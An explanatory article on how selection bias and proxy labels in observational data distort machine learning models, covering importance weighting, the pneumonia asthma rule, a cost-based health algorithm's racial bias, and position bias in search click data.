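# How bias in observational data passes into machine learning models, and why corrections are tied to particular datasets

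## How a biased sample produces a biased model

A machine learning model is a rule for predicting one thing from others, which a computer finds by fitting it to past records. Most of the records that developers use are observational data, meaning that they come from ordinary life or business and nobody controlled who entered them or what treatment each person received. Examples include hospital files, clicks on search results, old loan decisions and text from the web. A model trained on such records reflects both what they describe and how they were produced. If the process that produced them favoured some kinds of case over others, the model will make a systematic error when it is used. Statisticians call such an error bias, whether or not anyone intended it.

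Public health researchers make a related distinction between "designed" data, such as surveys and disease registries, and "organic" data, which are a by-product of another activity, such as providing health care. Organic data often come with only partial documentation of their validity or reliability, according to *Slow data public health*.

In *Sample Selection Bias Correction*, Rostamizadeh, Cortes and colleagues describe developers who want a model to detect a disease from age, weight, height and family history, and who train it on people who volunteered for a test. Volunteers are probably at higher risk than the general population, so the model fits volunteers, but a clinic would use it on everybody.

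### What training fits

A model predicts an outcome y, such as whether a person is ill, from inputs x, such as age and weight. Training searches a family of candidate rules for the one with the smallest average loss on the training records, where loss measures how far a prediction is from the recorded outcome. The chosen rule is called the learned function, h. Kimura and Hino (2024) explain in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that the average loss on the training records is an unbiased estimate of the average loss when the model is used, if both sets of cases come from the same distribution.

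A distribution, written p(x, y), states how common each combination of inputs and outcome is in the population where people will use the model. Observational data have passed through a filter on the way from that population. Let s = 1 for a case that enters the data and s = 0 for one that does not. The selection mechanism is the probability P(s = 1 | x, y) that a case with given inputs and a given outcome enters. For an individual case, statisticians also call this probability its propensity. Where some kinds of case have a higher propensity than others, the result is a biased sample, and training fits

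p(x, y | included)

while the users want p(x, y). Nothing in the fitting procedure tells the two apart. A model can reach the lowest possible loss on its training records and still be wrong about the population.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person has a condition, developers usually report two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags as having it. The false negative rate is the share of people with the condition whom the model misses. A difference in either rate between two groups, such as men and women, is called a group gap. Developers calculate all these figures by counting cases in a dataset, so a biased sample can make the figures inaccurate even when it has not harmed the model.

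### Four routes

Bias enters a model by four routes, and one invented population can show how they differ. It has 5,000 young people, of whom 10% are ill, and 5,000 old people, of whom 30% are ill, so 2,000 of the 10,000 people (20%) are ill. The model takes age as its input and predicts illness as the outcome.

Whether a person is included in the sample can depend only on the model's inputs, such as age. A clinic in a retirement town sees more old people than young ones, but ill and healthy people of the same age are equally likely to visit. Machine learning researchers call this covariate shift, when the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between training and use but the probability of each outcome given the inputs, p(y | x), stays the same.

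Inclusion can also depend on the outcome, as when people visit the clinic because they are ill. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, mention studies of job training, where people with higher incomes are more likely to report their earnings. A decision can also leave outcomes unobserved, as when a lender rejects an applicant and never learns whether they would have repaid. Statisticians call such data "not missing at random". According to *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), an analyst working with such data cannot ignore the selection process and has to model the unobserved quantities that drive it.

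A third possibility is that the data include everyone but record the wrong label. Suppose the label is a diagnosis, and doctors diagnose 90% of the old people who are ill but only half of the young people who are. The recorded rates are then 27% for the old, 5% for the young and 16% overall. A diagnosis here is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) restricts its analysis of biased samples to cases where the recorded values can be trusted. It calls the alternative a much harder problem that needs substantive knowledge and model assumptions.

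Finally, earlier decisions can change the outcomes themselves. Suppose doctors have already given every old person a preventive drug, which cut the illness rate in that group from 30% to 10%. The complete and accurate records now show a rate of 10% at every age, so a model trained on them predicts the same risk for young and old. A hospital that used this model to decide who needs the drug would withdraw the drug from the old people it protects. Such decisions are common in medical records. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, considers a model that predicts the side-effects of a treatment. Doctors choose who gets the treatment, so the treated patients are not a random sample. Zadrozny advises giving the model every variable that the doctors used in choosing, even those with no direct bearing on side-effects. The routes also combine, as when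 both treatment and the recording of outcomes are non-random. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) calls this a double selection problem.

Giving some cases more weight than others can correct for errors in which cases were included in the sample. By itself, weighting doesn't fix wrong labels or outcomes that treatment has altered, because the records don't contain the correct label or the outcome without treatment.

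### When inclusion depends on the inputs

In this example, 10% of young people and 50% of old people enter the data. The table shows this sample next to a second one, discussed later, in which entry depends on illness.

| | Population | Sample if age decides inclusion | Sample if illness decides inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people who are ill | 500 of 5,000 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 250 of 700 (35.7%) |
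| Old people who are ill | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 750 of 2,500 (30%) | 750 of 1,100 (68.2%) |
| Everyone who is ill | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 800 of 3,000 (26.7%) | 1,000 of 1,800 (55.6%) |
| Overall rate after weighting by age | 20% | 20% | 51.9% |

When selection depends only on age, the illness rate within each age group stays the same, but the sample's mix of ages raises the overall rate from 20% to 26.7%. Weighting is a simple correction. One in ten young people entered the sample, so each counts as ten, and one in two old people entered, so each counts as two. The 50 ill young people then count as 500 and the 750 ill old people as 1,500, which restores the original 2,000 in 10,000.

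This kind of bias damages only some models. A model that makes a separate prediction for each age group gives 10% and 30%, both correct. A model too simple to use age predicts 26.7% for everyone. Real models are often flexible in some respects and rigid in others, and a rigid model fits best where there are the most records.

A biased sample can distort a model's measured error rates even when its predicted risks are correct. Suppose the clinic flags anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 20%, which includes all the old people and none of the young. In the population, this rule flags 3,500 of 8,000 healthy people, a false positive rate of 43.8%, and misses 500 of 2,000 ill people, a false negative rate of 25%. In the sample, the same rule has a false positive rate of 79.5% (1,750 of 2,200) and a false negative rate of 6.3% (50 of 800). A developer who looked only at the sample would greatly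 overestimate how often the rule flags healthy people and how well it finds ill ones. Weighting each young person in the sample by ten and each old person by two corrects both rates.

### Importance weighting

The general form of this repair is importance weighting, which counts each training case in inverse proportion to its chance of having entered the data. It follows from Bayes' rule. Among included cases, the combination of inputs x and outcome y occurs with probability

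p(x, y | s = 1) = P(s = 1 | x, y) · p(x, y) / P(s = 1)

where P(s = 1) is the share of the whole population that enters. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, turn the equation round so that it yields the population from the sample:

p(x, y) = w(x, y) · p(x, y | s = 1), where w(x, y) = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y)

Now take the quantity that training ought to minimise, the average loss over the population, and substitute:

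Σ p(x, y) · loss(h(x), y) = Σ p(x, y | s = 1) · w(x, y) · loss(h(x), y)

The right-hand side averages the loss over included cases only, after multiplying each case's loss by its weight w. A developer who trains in the usual way with these weights minimises an unbiased estimate of the population loss. In the clinic's sample P(s = 1) is 0.3, so a young person gets the weight 0.3/0.1 = 3 and an old person gets 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. These weights have the same five-to-one ratio as 10 and 2. Since P(s = 1) is the same for every case, it does not affect which rule has the lowest weighted loss.

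If inclusion depends only on the inputs, the weight simplifies to P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x), and the developer can estimate it without knowing any outcomes outside the sample. Cortes and colleagues point out that the developer need only count how often each x occurs in the training sample and in a large unlabelled collection that represents the population. For the clinic, that collection could be a census of ages.

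The derivation requires that the inclusion probabilities be known or estimated well. It also requires that every kind of case in the population had some chance of entering the data, because the weight divides by that chance. This second condition is called overlap, or common support. If the clinic had seen no young people, there would be no records to weight up, and any figure for the young would be a guess.

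Even when overlap holds, weighting can be unreliable if a group has very few records. Suppose 5 young people had entered instead of 500. Each would count as a thousand, and one more ill person among the five would raise the estimated illness rate of the young by 20 percentage points and that of the whole population by 10. Kimura and Hino report that importance weighting is numerically unstable in small samples for this reason. One remedy in their survey raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the extreme weights but restores some of the bias. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, even when none of them is extreme. By the standard formula, the clinic's 3,000 records carry about as much information as 1,667 equally weighted ones.

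The requirement to know the inclusion probabilities is usually the harder one to meet. Survey designers may set these probabilities, but nobody sets them in observational data, and *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) notes that the selection mechanism is often far too complex to derive explicit weights. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, agree that developers rarely observe the mechanism, because so many things determine whether a person takes part in a study or seeks care. They tested what happens when an analyst can see only some of the variables that drive inclusion. In one set of trials, they simulated biased selection from 255,612 participants in All of Us, a large US health research programme, trained models on the selected people, and used weights to estimate how the models would perform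 on the full cohort. Weights built only from the visible variables understated the models' loss in 18% of these trials, and in 71% of trials on fully synthetic data. The average shortfall was small, but an analyst could not tell from the weights which estimates were too optimistic.

### When inclusion depends on the outcome

Suppose instead that 50% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in the population of 10,000 enter the data, regardless of age. In the resulting sample of 1,800 people, the illness rate is 35.7% among the young and 68.2% among the old, while the true rates are 10% and 30%. This time the rates within each group are wrong, so any model that learns them accurately will be wrong too. A clinic that used such a model to flag everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would flag the entire population.

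A developer might notice that the data include 22% of the old but only 14% of the young, and weight the sample by age. This lowers the overall rate from 55.6% to 51.9%, which is still more than two and a half times the true rate of 20%, because age is the wrong variable to correct for.

The developer could not have found this out from the sample, because a different population could have produced the same sample. Suppose a second population also has 5,000 young people and 5,000 old, and that 35.7% of the young and 68.2% of the old are ill. Suppose also that selection depends only on age, with 14% of the young and 22% of the old entering the sample. The sample then contains 700 young people, 250 of them ill, and 1,100 old people, 750 of them ill, which are the same counts as in the developer's sample. In this second population, weighting by age gives the correct illness rate, 51.9%. No calculation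 on the 1,800 records can show which of the two populations they came from. Statisticians say that the illness rates are not identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not fix them to a single value.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove the general result with a construction of this kind. Half of the people at every level of x have the outcome, and people enter the sample with probability α if they have it and β if they do not. The outcome rate in the sample is then α/(α + β), which is 83% when α is 50% and β is 10%. A population with a true rate of 83% and no selection would produce identical data. Their theorem states that p(y | x) can be recovered from the biased sample alone if and only if inclusion is independent of the outcome given the inputs. When this condition fails, no method can recover p(y | x) without added assumptions or outside data.

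Testing on held-out cases, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not reveal this bias. If the developer sets aside a fifth of the 1,800 records before training, the held-out people will also show rates near 35.7% and 68.2%, and the model will look excellent. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, make the same argument about image recognition, where developers gather training and test pictures in the same way. They argue that a biased test set typically overstates accuracy, partly because a model can score well through a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. For example, a model may label a picture "ship" just because it contains water. Goldman and Tsotsos also call dataset bias an unsolvable problem, which seems too strong as a general claim, since they allow that every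 X-ray taken at one hospital in a year could serve as a random sample for that hospital if its X-rays change little from year to year.

Selection by outcome preserves some information about the population. The odds of illness (ill people divided by healthy ones) are 3.86 times as high for the old as for the young in both the population and the sample. Bareinboim and colleagues note that this odds ratio can be recovered in such a design even though the rates cannot. A model trained on the sample may therefore rank people correctly by risk while overestimating every risk.

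Estimating the rates themselves requires information from outside the sample. If someone knew that half of the ill and a tenth of the healthy had entered, the formula above would apply unchanged, since w may depend on y. Each ill person would count as two and each healthy person as ten, giving 2,000 ill and 8,000 healthy. The overall illness rate would also be enough if the developer could assume that only illness affected inclusion. If a registry puts that rate at 20%, ill people make up 55.6% of the sample but 20% of the population, so each gets a weight of 0.36, and by the same reasoning each healthy person gets 1.8. The estimated illness rates are then 10% for the young and 30% for the old. If age had also affected inclusion, the same weights would have given wrong rates, and nothing in the sample would have revealed the error.

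Bareinboim and colleagues describe another way in. Sometimes a further variable c, such as having symptoms, accounts for the whole link between illness and inclusion. If the biased sample records c, and an outside source shows how common each value of c is at each age, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c, s = 1) · p(c | x)

The first factor comes from the biased sample and the second from the outside source.

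### More data from the same source

If the population were a thousand times larger and the selection mechanism stayed the same, the 1,800 records would become 1.8 million, but the percentages would still be 35.7% and 68.2%. A larger sample reduces random error, which varies from one draw to the next, but selection shifts every draw in the same direction, so the estimate converges on the wrong value.

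Meng gives an exact account of this for averages. The gap between a sample average and the population average always equals

ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population on record, σ measures how much people differ in the quantity of interest, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's value and whether the data include that person. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, random or not. Under random sampling, ρ is close to zero and tends to get closer as the population grows. If selection favours certain values, ρ stays at some fixed size, and the error then depends on the fraction of the population on record, not the number of records. Recording everyone would remove the error, but recording much less than everyone leaves most of it in place.

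Even a very small correlation can make a large sample uninformative. Using a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for the stated intention to vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, estimate Trump's share no better than a simple random sample of about 400. In the illness example, ρ is about 0.42, and the 1,800 people give an estimate of the overall rate about as accurate as one from one or two people picked at random.

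During the 2021 vaccination campaign, survey estimates could be checked against official counts of first doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison for three surveys of American adults. One recruited through Facebook and drew about 250,000 responses a week, but by mid-May it overstated uptake by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people, recruited much more carefully, was off by 4.2 points, and its margins of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was less accurate than would be expected from a random sample of ten people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in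 India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with 2,700.

All three American surveys used weights. The Facebook survey's weights included age and gender but not education or race, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. The Census Bureau weighted by education and race but still overstated uptake by more than 10 points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos panel by age and gender alone. The reweighted round overestimated uptake by 2 points, while the Facebook survey overestimated it by 11 in the same period. Most of the difference must therefore come from who answered. Bradley and colleagues suggest political partisanship and rural residence as possible causes, and neither of the big surveys weighted for these.

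These results concern averages, but the lesson carries over to models, which are more complicated. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies Meng's result to enlarging training sets. Zadrozny had already seen something similar in an experiment with the Adult dataset, a public collection of census records. Zadrozny drew training samples in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to appear as older people, so that inclusion depended only on age, one of the inputs. Zadrozny then compared four kinds of model trained on these samples with versions trained on unbiased ones. For logistic regression, which models p(y | x) directly, the harm from the bias faded as the samples grew. For a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between the classes, the gap between the two versions did not close. Decision trees did well, contrary to Zadrozny's expectation. Naive Bayes, which treats the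 inputs as independent of one another within each class, made more errors as the biased samples grew.

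## Hospital records: treatment and spending mistaken for health

Weighting cannot help when the records are accurate but measure something other than what the model's users need to know. Two medical models went wrong this way. One was trained on records of patients whose treatment had already changed their outcomes. The other predicted how much patients' care would cost, when its users wanted to know how ill the patients were.

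### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models predicted each patient's probability of death, so doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

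The project nevertheless judged the networks too risky to use on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Another method in the project produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this care lowered their death rate below the average. Without hospital care, asthmatics are at much higher risk than other patients, so a doctor who relied on the rule would have sent home some of the people most likely to die there.

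The records support an estimate of

P(death | asthma, usual care)

while the decision to send someone home depends on

P(death | asthma, sent home)

Hospitals had sent few asthmatics home, so the records hold little evidence about what happens to asthmatics who are sent home. This is a lack of overlap in treatment rather than in who is included in the data. Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because the held-out asthmatics had also received intensive care, so the asthma rule would have improved a model's score.

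The developers knew they could remove the asthma rule from a neural network by retraining it without asthmatics, deleting the asthma input, or relabelling every asthmatic in the data as a death. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective without anyone noticing. The developers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned to treat asthma as lowering risk, but the effect was a single visible number that a person could change.

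### A model that experts can edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. They fitted a generalised additive model, which has the form

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve that converts one input, such as age or temperature, into points of risk. Each curve can bend to fit the data, whereas logistic regression uses only straight lines. Training builds the curves from many small decision trees and repeats the process on 100 resampled versions of the data, which shows how stable each curve is. It then searches for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error. The pneumonia model kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, which gave it 56 terms in all. An expert can view each term as a graph or heat map.

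Suppose a patient's terms other than asthma add up to −2.2, which gives a predicted risk of about 10%. If asthma contributes −0.5, the total falls to −2.7 and the predicted risk to 6.3%. If an expert deletes the asthma term, the prediction returns to 10%. If the expert instead redraws it as +0.5, the prediction becomes 15.4%. Neither edit changes the other terms, and because every curve averages zero across the training patients, deleting one has little effect on the average prediction.

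The additive model was readable without losing accuracy. It reached an AUC of 0.857 on held-out patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. It was also as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk by Caruana.

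The additive model also learned the asthma rule, and Caruana and colleagues propose either deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Neither change comes from the data. Deleting the term treats asthma as irrelevant, which still underestimates the risk for an asthmatic at home. Redrawing it corrects the direction of the effect, but an expert has to choose the size from medical knowledge.

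Editing a finished model also differs from removing the asthma column and retraining. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining without an input changes the curves of correlated inputs. The remaining inputs include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which many asthmatics presumably have, so some of the false reassurance about asthma could come back through wheezing.

### What the editor has to know

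The asthma rule was easy to spot because it contradicts what doctors know, but explaining it also required knowing where these hospitals sent asthmatic patients. Other curves are harder to judge. In the additive model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and researchers on the 1990s project had noticed neither effect. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before anyone changes the curves. This caution is sensible because people with a history of chest pain may simply seek help at an earlier stage of pneumonia. In that case, their risk might still be lower at home, and deleting the curve would make the model worse.

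The curve for age has a small jump at 67 and another at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in health insurance could explain the jump at 67. The jump at 86 might arise because doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an artefact of the model. The model also assigns a lower risk to patients who did not have a blood test for urea nitrogen, apparently because doctors seldom order it for people who look healthy. If a hospital started testing everyone, this part of the model would stop working, even though pneumonia itself had not changed.

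A rule that nobody notices stays in the model and affects decisions, and inspection gets harder as models grow. In a second example from the same paper, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The model had more than 4,000 terms. They did not try to go through them all, and instead showed the six largest terms for each of three patients. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, but a rule that matters only to a small group of patients can rank low on most measures of importance and still be dangerous to that group.

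Whether a curve needs editing also depends on the decision the model is used for. In the readmission model, patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits a year have a lower risk of returning, and many of them are dialysis patients under regular care. Their low scores help the hospital predict who will return with their current care, but it would be dangerous for a manager to use those scores as grounds for cutting the visits.

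In keynote slides, Caruana (2017) imagines a model with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95, and argues that it is unsafe until a human expert can understand and edit it. The pneumonia case supports this as a minimum requirement but does not show that it is enough, since an expert can only repair what looks wrong.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

In the second case, the inputs and outcomes were accurate and the model predicted well, but the label was a proxy. US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year.

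*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used software product at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. It ran the software three times a year, as Obermeyer explains in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*.

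The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the later costs and the medical records, so they could compare the health of Black and white patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At a given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia, according to laboratory results and vital signs.

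The software forecast spending acceptably for both Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A developer who checked only whether the scores matched later costs in both groups would have found almost nothing wrong.

The bias arose because the relation between cost and illness differed by race. Care for Black patients in the study cost more than care for white patients overall, because Black patients were sicker, but it cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, which affect poorer patients even when they have insurance, and to distrust and discrimination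 in the care itself. When one group receives less care for the same illness, an accurate forecast of cost will understate that group's need.

### Training on other labels

To test how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data. The models all left out race and differed only in their label. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients in the remaining third of the data who scored above each model's 97th percentile.

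| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the others, so a health system that looked only at predictive performance would have had little reason to prefer one label over another. The racial make-up of the top group varied much more than performance did, with the share of Black patients almost doubling between the first row and the last. Black patients made up 11.9% of the whole sample.

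The study's best-known figure, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation rather than from any of these models. The simulation started with the commercial scores and replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used the patients' actual number of conditions, which a model can only predict, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label achieved.

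Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training process but changed the label from future cost to an index combining predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was to be expected, because the test measured health and the new label included it. The comparison also used scores calculated on existing records, so it does not show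 whether patients' care changed.

### What another hospital can reuse

An edited curve is the correction most closely tied to its original dataset. If a hospital does not send asthmatics straight to intensive care, a model trained on its own records may already show that asthma raises risk and need no edit. If the hospital instead adopts the edited pneumonia model, it also gets dozens of other terms that reflect how other hospitals treated and recorded patients in the 1990s. In those data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, a code for "normal" or "not measured", and nobody has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A hospital that enters a normal pulse as 70 would be using a part of the heart-rate curve that is based on no data. Caruana and colleagues report no test of an edited model at another hospital.

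The new label is better supported, since an index that included health also reduced the bias in national data. But chronic conditions are still a proxy for health, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. People who rarely see a doctor can look healthy by this measure, just as they look inexpensive to treat when the label is spending.

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on laboratory measurements. Each model had to find people whose blood tests indicated an unrecorded disease, and could select 10% of all participants for testing. For diabetes, the model trained on laboratory values found 89% of the unrecorded cases among non-white participants, while the one trained on diagnoses found 32%. Both models found the same share among white participants.

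Almost all of this large gain in detection came from giving non-white participants a larger share of the same number of tests. The laboratory-trained model selected 74% of the non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, compared with 26% for the other model. Under either model, about 3% of those selected had diabetes, barely above the 2.6% rate among non-white participants as a whole. The better label moved tests towards the group with more undiagnosed diabetes, but it did not make the model much better at identifying who in that group had it.

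Clinical measurements can also have problems. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, gives the example of kidney function in the United Kingdom, where the standard equations used to include a correction for ethnicity. Critics have questioned the correction because it may alter Black patients' estimates and therefore their access to specialist care or a transplant. A developer who replaced cost with estimated kidney function as a measure of health could unknowingly carry that older correction into a model.

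The habit of checking the target transfers most readily, and software can do part of the checking. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method that uses small samples to compare how well candidate labels serve different groups. The study reports that, in a test with 1,024 patients, the method could identify the least biased label among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. Such a tool can rank the labels a hospital already has, but if those labels all depend on access to care, the hospital needs some other measure of health.

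*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, a 2026 framework, proposes a "proxy audit" before deployment to check what the target measures and for whom. For the care-management software, that would have meant linking claims to clinical records and comparing illness among patients with equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The framework adds that some inequality appears only later. Even if the software offers places fairly, enrolment also depends on trust, language and whether staff can reach the patient, so health systems should keep reporting who enrols.

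### How far practice has changed

Hospitals now check for bias more often, but the available figures do not show whether they check the label. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a US government-funded survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 74% had evaluated at least some of their models for bias. The share that had evaluated all or most of them rose from 44% to 57% in a year. Another 21% did not know whether their hospital had done so.

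These numbers are hard to interpret because "evaluated for bias" can refer to many different checks. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed a check that compared predicted with actual costs by race. They found the problem in software used to identify high-risk patients, and this use is growing. In the same survey, 87% of hospitals with predictive AI used it to identify high-risk outpatients, up nine percentage points from 2023.

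Cost is still used as a target. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that organisations still often use cost data to allocate resources or find high-risk patients, and the 2026 review notes that researchers still often use spending or the number of visits to measure health.

Many hospitals would also find it hard to change a label. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplies their electronic records, so someone else had usually chosen the target. An analysis of 2023 survey data, reported by Healthcare Dive, found that hospitals were more likely to test for accuracy and bias locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or built their own models.

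In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (November 2026) argued that hospitals are still adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Runquist wants health systems to audit products before buying them and to require transparency in their vendor contracts, with a tiered version for small hospitals and those that serve poorer patients.

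## Search engines: clicks that depend on where a result was shown

Search engines often learn from a proxy label too. Their developers want to rank results by relevance, meaning how well each result answers the query. Experts can judge relevance, but they are expensive and can't judge searches of someone's private files. Developers therefore often train on clicks, which cost almost nothing to collect.

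A click depends partly on where the search engine put the result, an effect called position bias. People look at the top of the page first and often go no further, so a mediocre result at rank 1 can attract more clicks than an excellent one at rank 8. If developers use these clicks to train a new ranker, the model that orders the results, it will partly learn to copy the previous ranker's order. The copied order then influences the next batch of clicks.

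A search engine can measure how position affects clicks by moving a result down the page and counting the clicks it loses. The hospitals in the pneumonia project could not run a comparable experiment, because it would have meant sending asthmatics home to see how many died.

### Counting a click by its chance of being seen

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, start from a simple model of users. A person clicks a result if they examine it and find it relevant, and whether they examine it depends only on its rank:

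P(click) = P(examined | rank) × P(relevant)

A user who clicks a result has seen it and wanted it, but a user who doesn't click may have rejected the result or never looked at it. We can't learn anything about the relevance of a result that nobody examined. Examination is therefore the selection mechanism, and the propensity is the probability that a user examines a result at a given rank.

The correction uses importance weighting, which divides each click by the probability that a user examines a result at that rank. If users examine rank 3 one time in three, a click there counts as three. Suppose a search engine answers the same query 900 times, always with document A at rank 1, which everyone examines, and document B at rank 3. A is relevant to 30% of these users and B to 60%. A gets 270 clicks and B gets 180, so A looks more relevant from the raw counts. After weighting, B has 540 clicks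 to A's 270, the same 2:1 ratio as their true relevance.

This method is called inverse propensity scoring. If pₖ is the probability that a user examines rank k, a relevant result there contributes pₖ × 1/pₖ = 1 weighted click on average, whatever its rank. Joachims and colleagues use this to score a new ranker on old clicks. They want relevant results to have low rank numbers, so they minimise

Σ (rank in the new order) / (examination probability at the old rank)

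where the sum runs over the clicked results only. The developer never has to decide why a user did not click something.

The overlap condition applies here too. If the old ranker left a good page out of the results altogether, weighting cannot correct for the omission because the page has no clicks to weight.

Users also click irrelevant results by mistake. Joachims and colleagues show that, given enough data, these mistakes don't change which ranker comes out best, as long as people click relevant results more often than irrelevant ones and neither rate varies with rank. The second requirement fails if people trust the search engine and click the top result because it is at the top. Developers can extend the model to include this "trust bias", but they then have more to estimate.

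### Estimating examination by swapping results

A click log does not record what people looked at. To estimate it, Joachims and colleagues swap the top result with the result at rank k in a random share of searches. They then compare how often users click the formerly top result in its two positions. Chance decides which searches get the swap, so the result is equally relevant in both groups on average, and relevance cancels out:

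pₖ / p₁ = (click rate after the move to rank k) / (click rate at rank 1)

If users click these results 30% of the time at rank 1 and 10% of the time at rank 3, they examine rank 3 a third as often as rank 1. The correction needs only this ratio, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

Swaps worsen the results for the users who see them, especially when the best result moves far down the page. In *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) avoided deliberate swaps by using logs from several rankers. Most search companies have such logs, often because they assigned users at random to an old version or a new one. If one ranker puts a document at rank 2 and another puts it at rank 5, the choice of ranker has the same effect as a swap. This method works only if the rankers received the same mix of queries.

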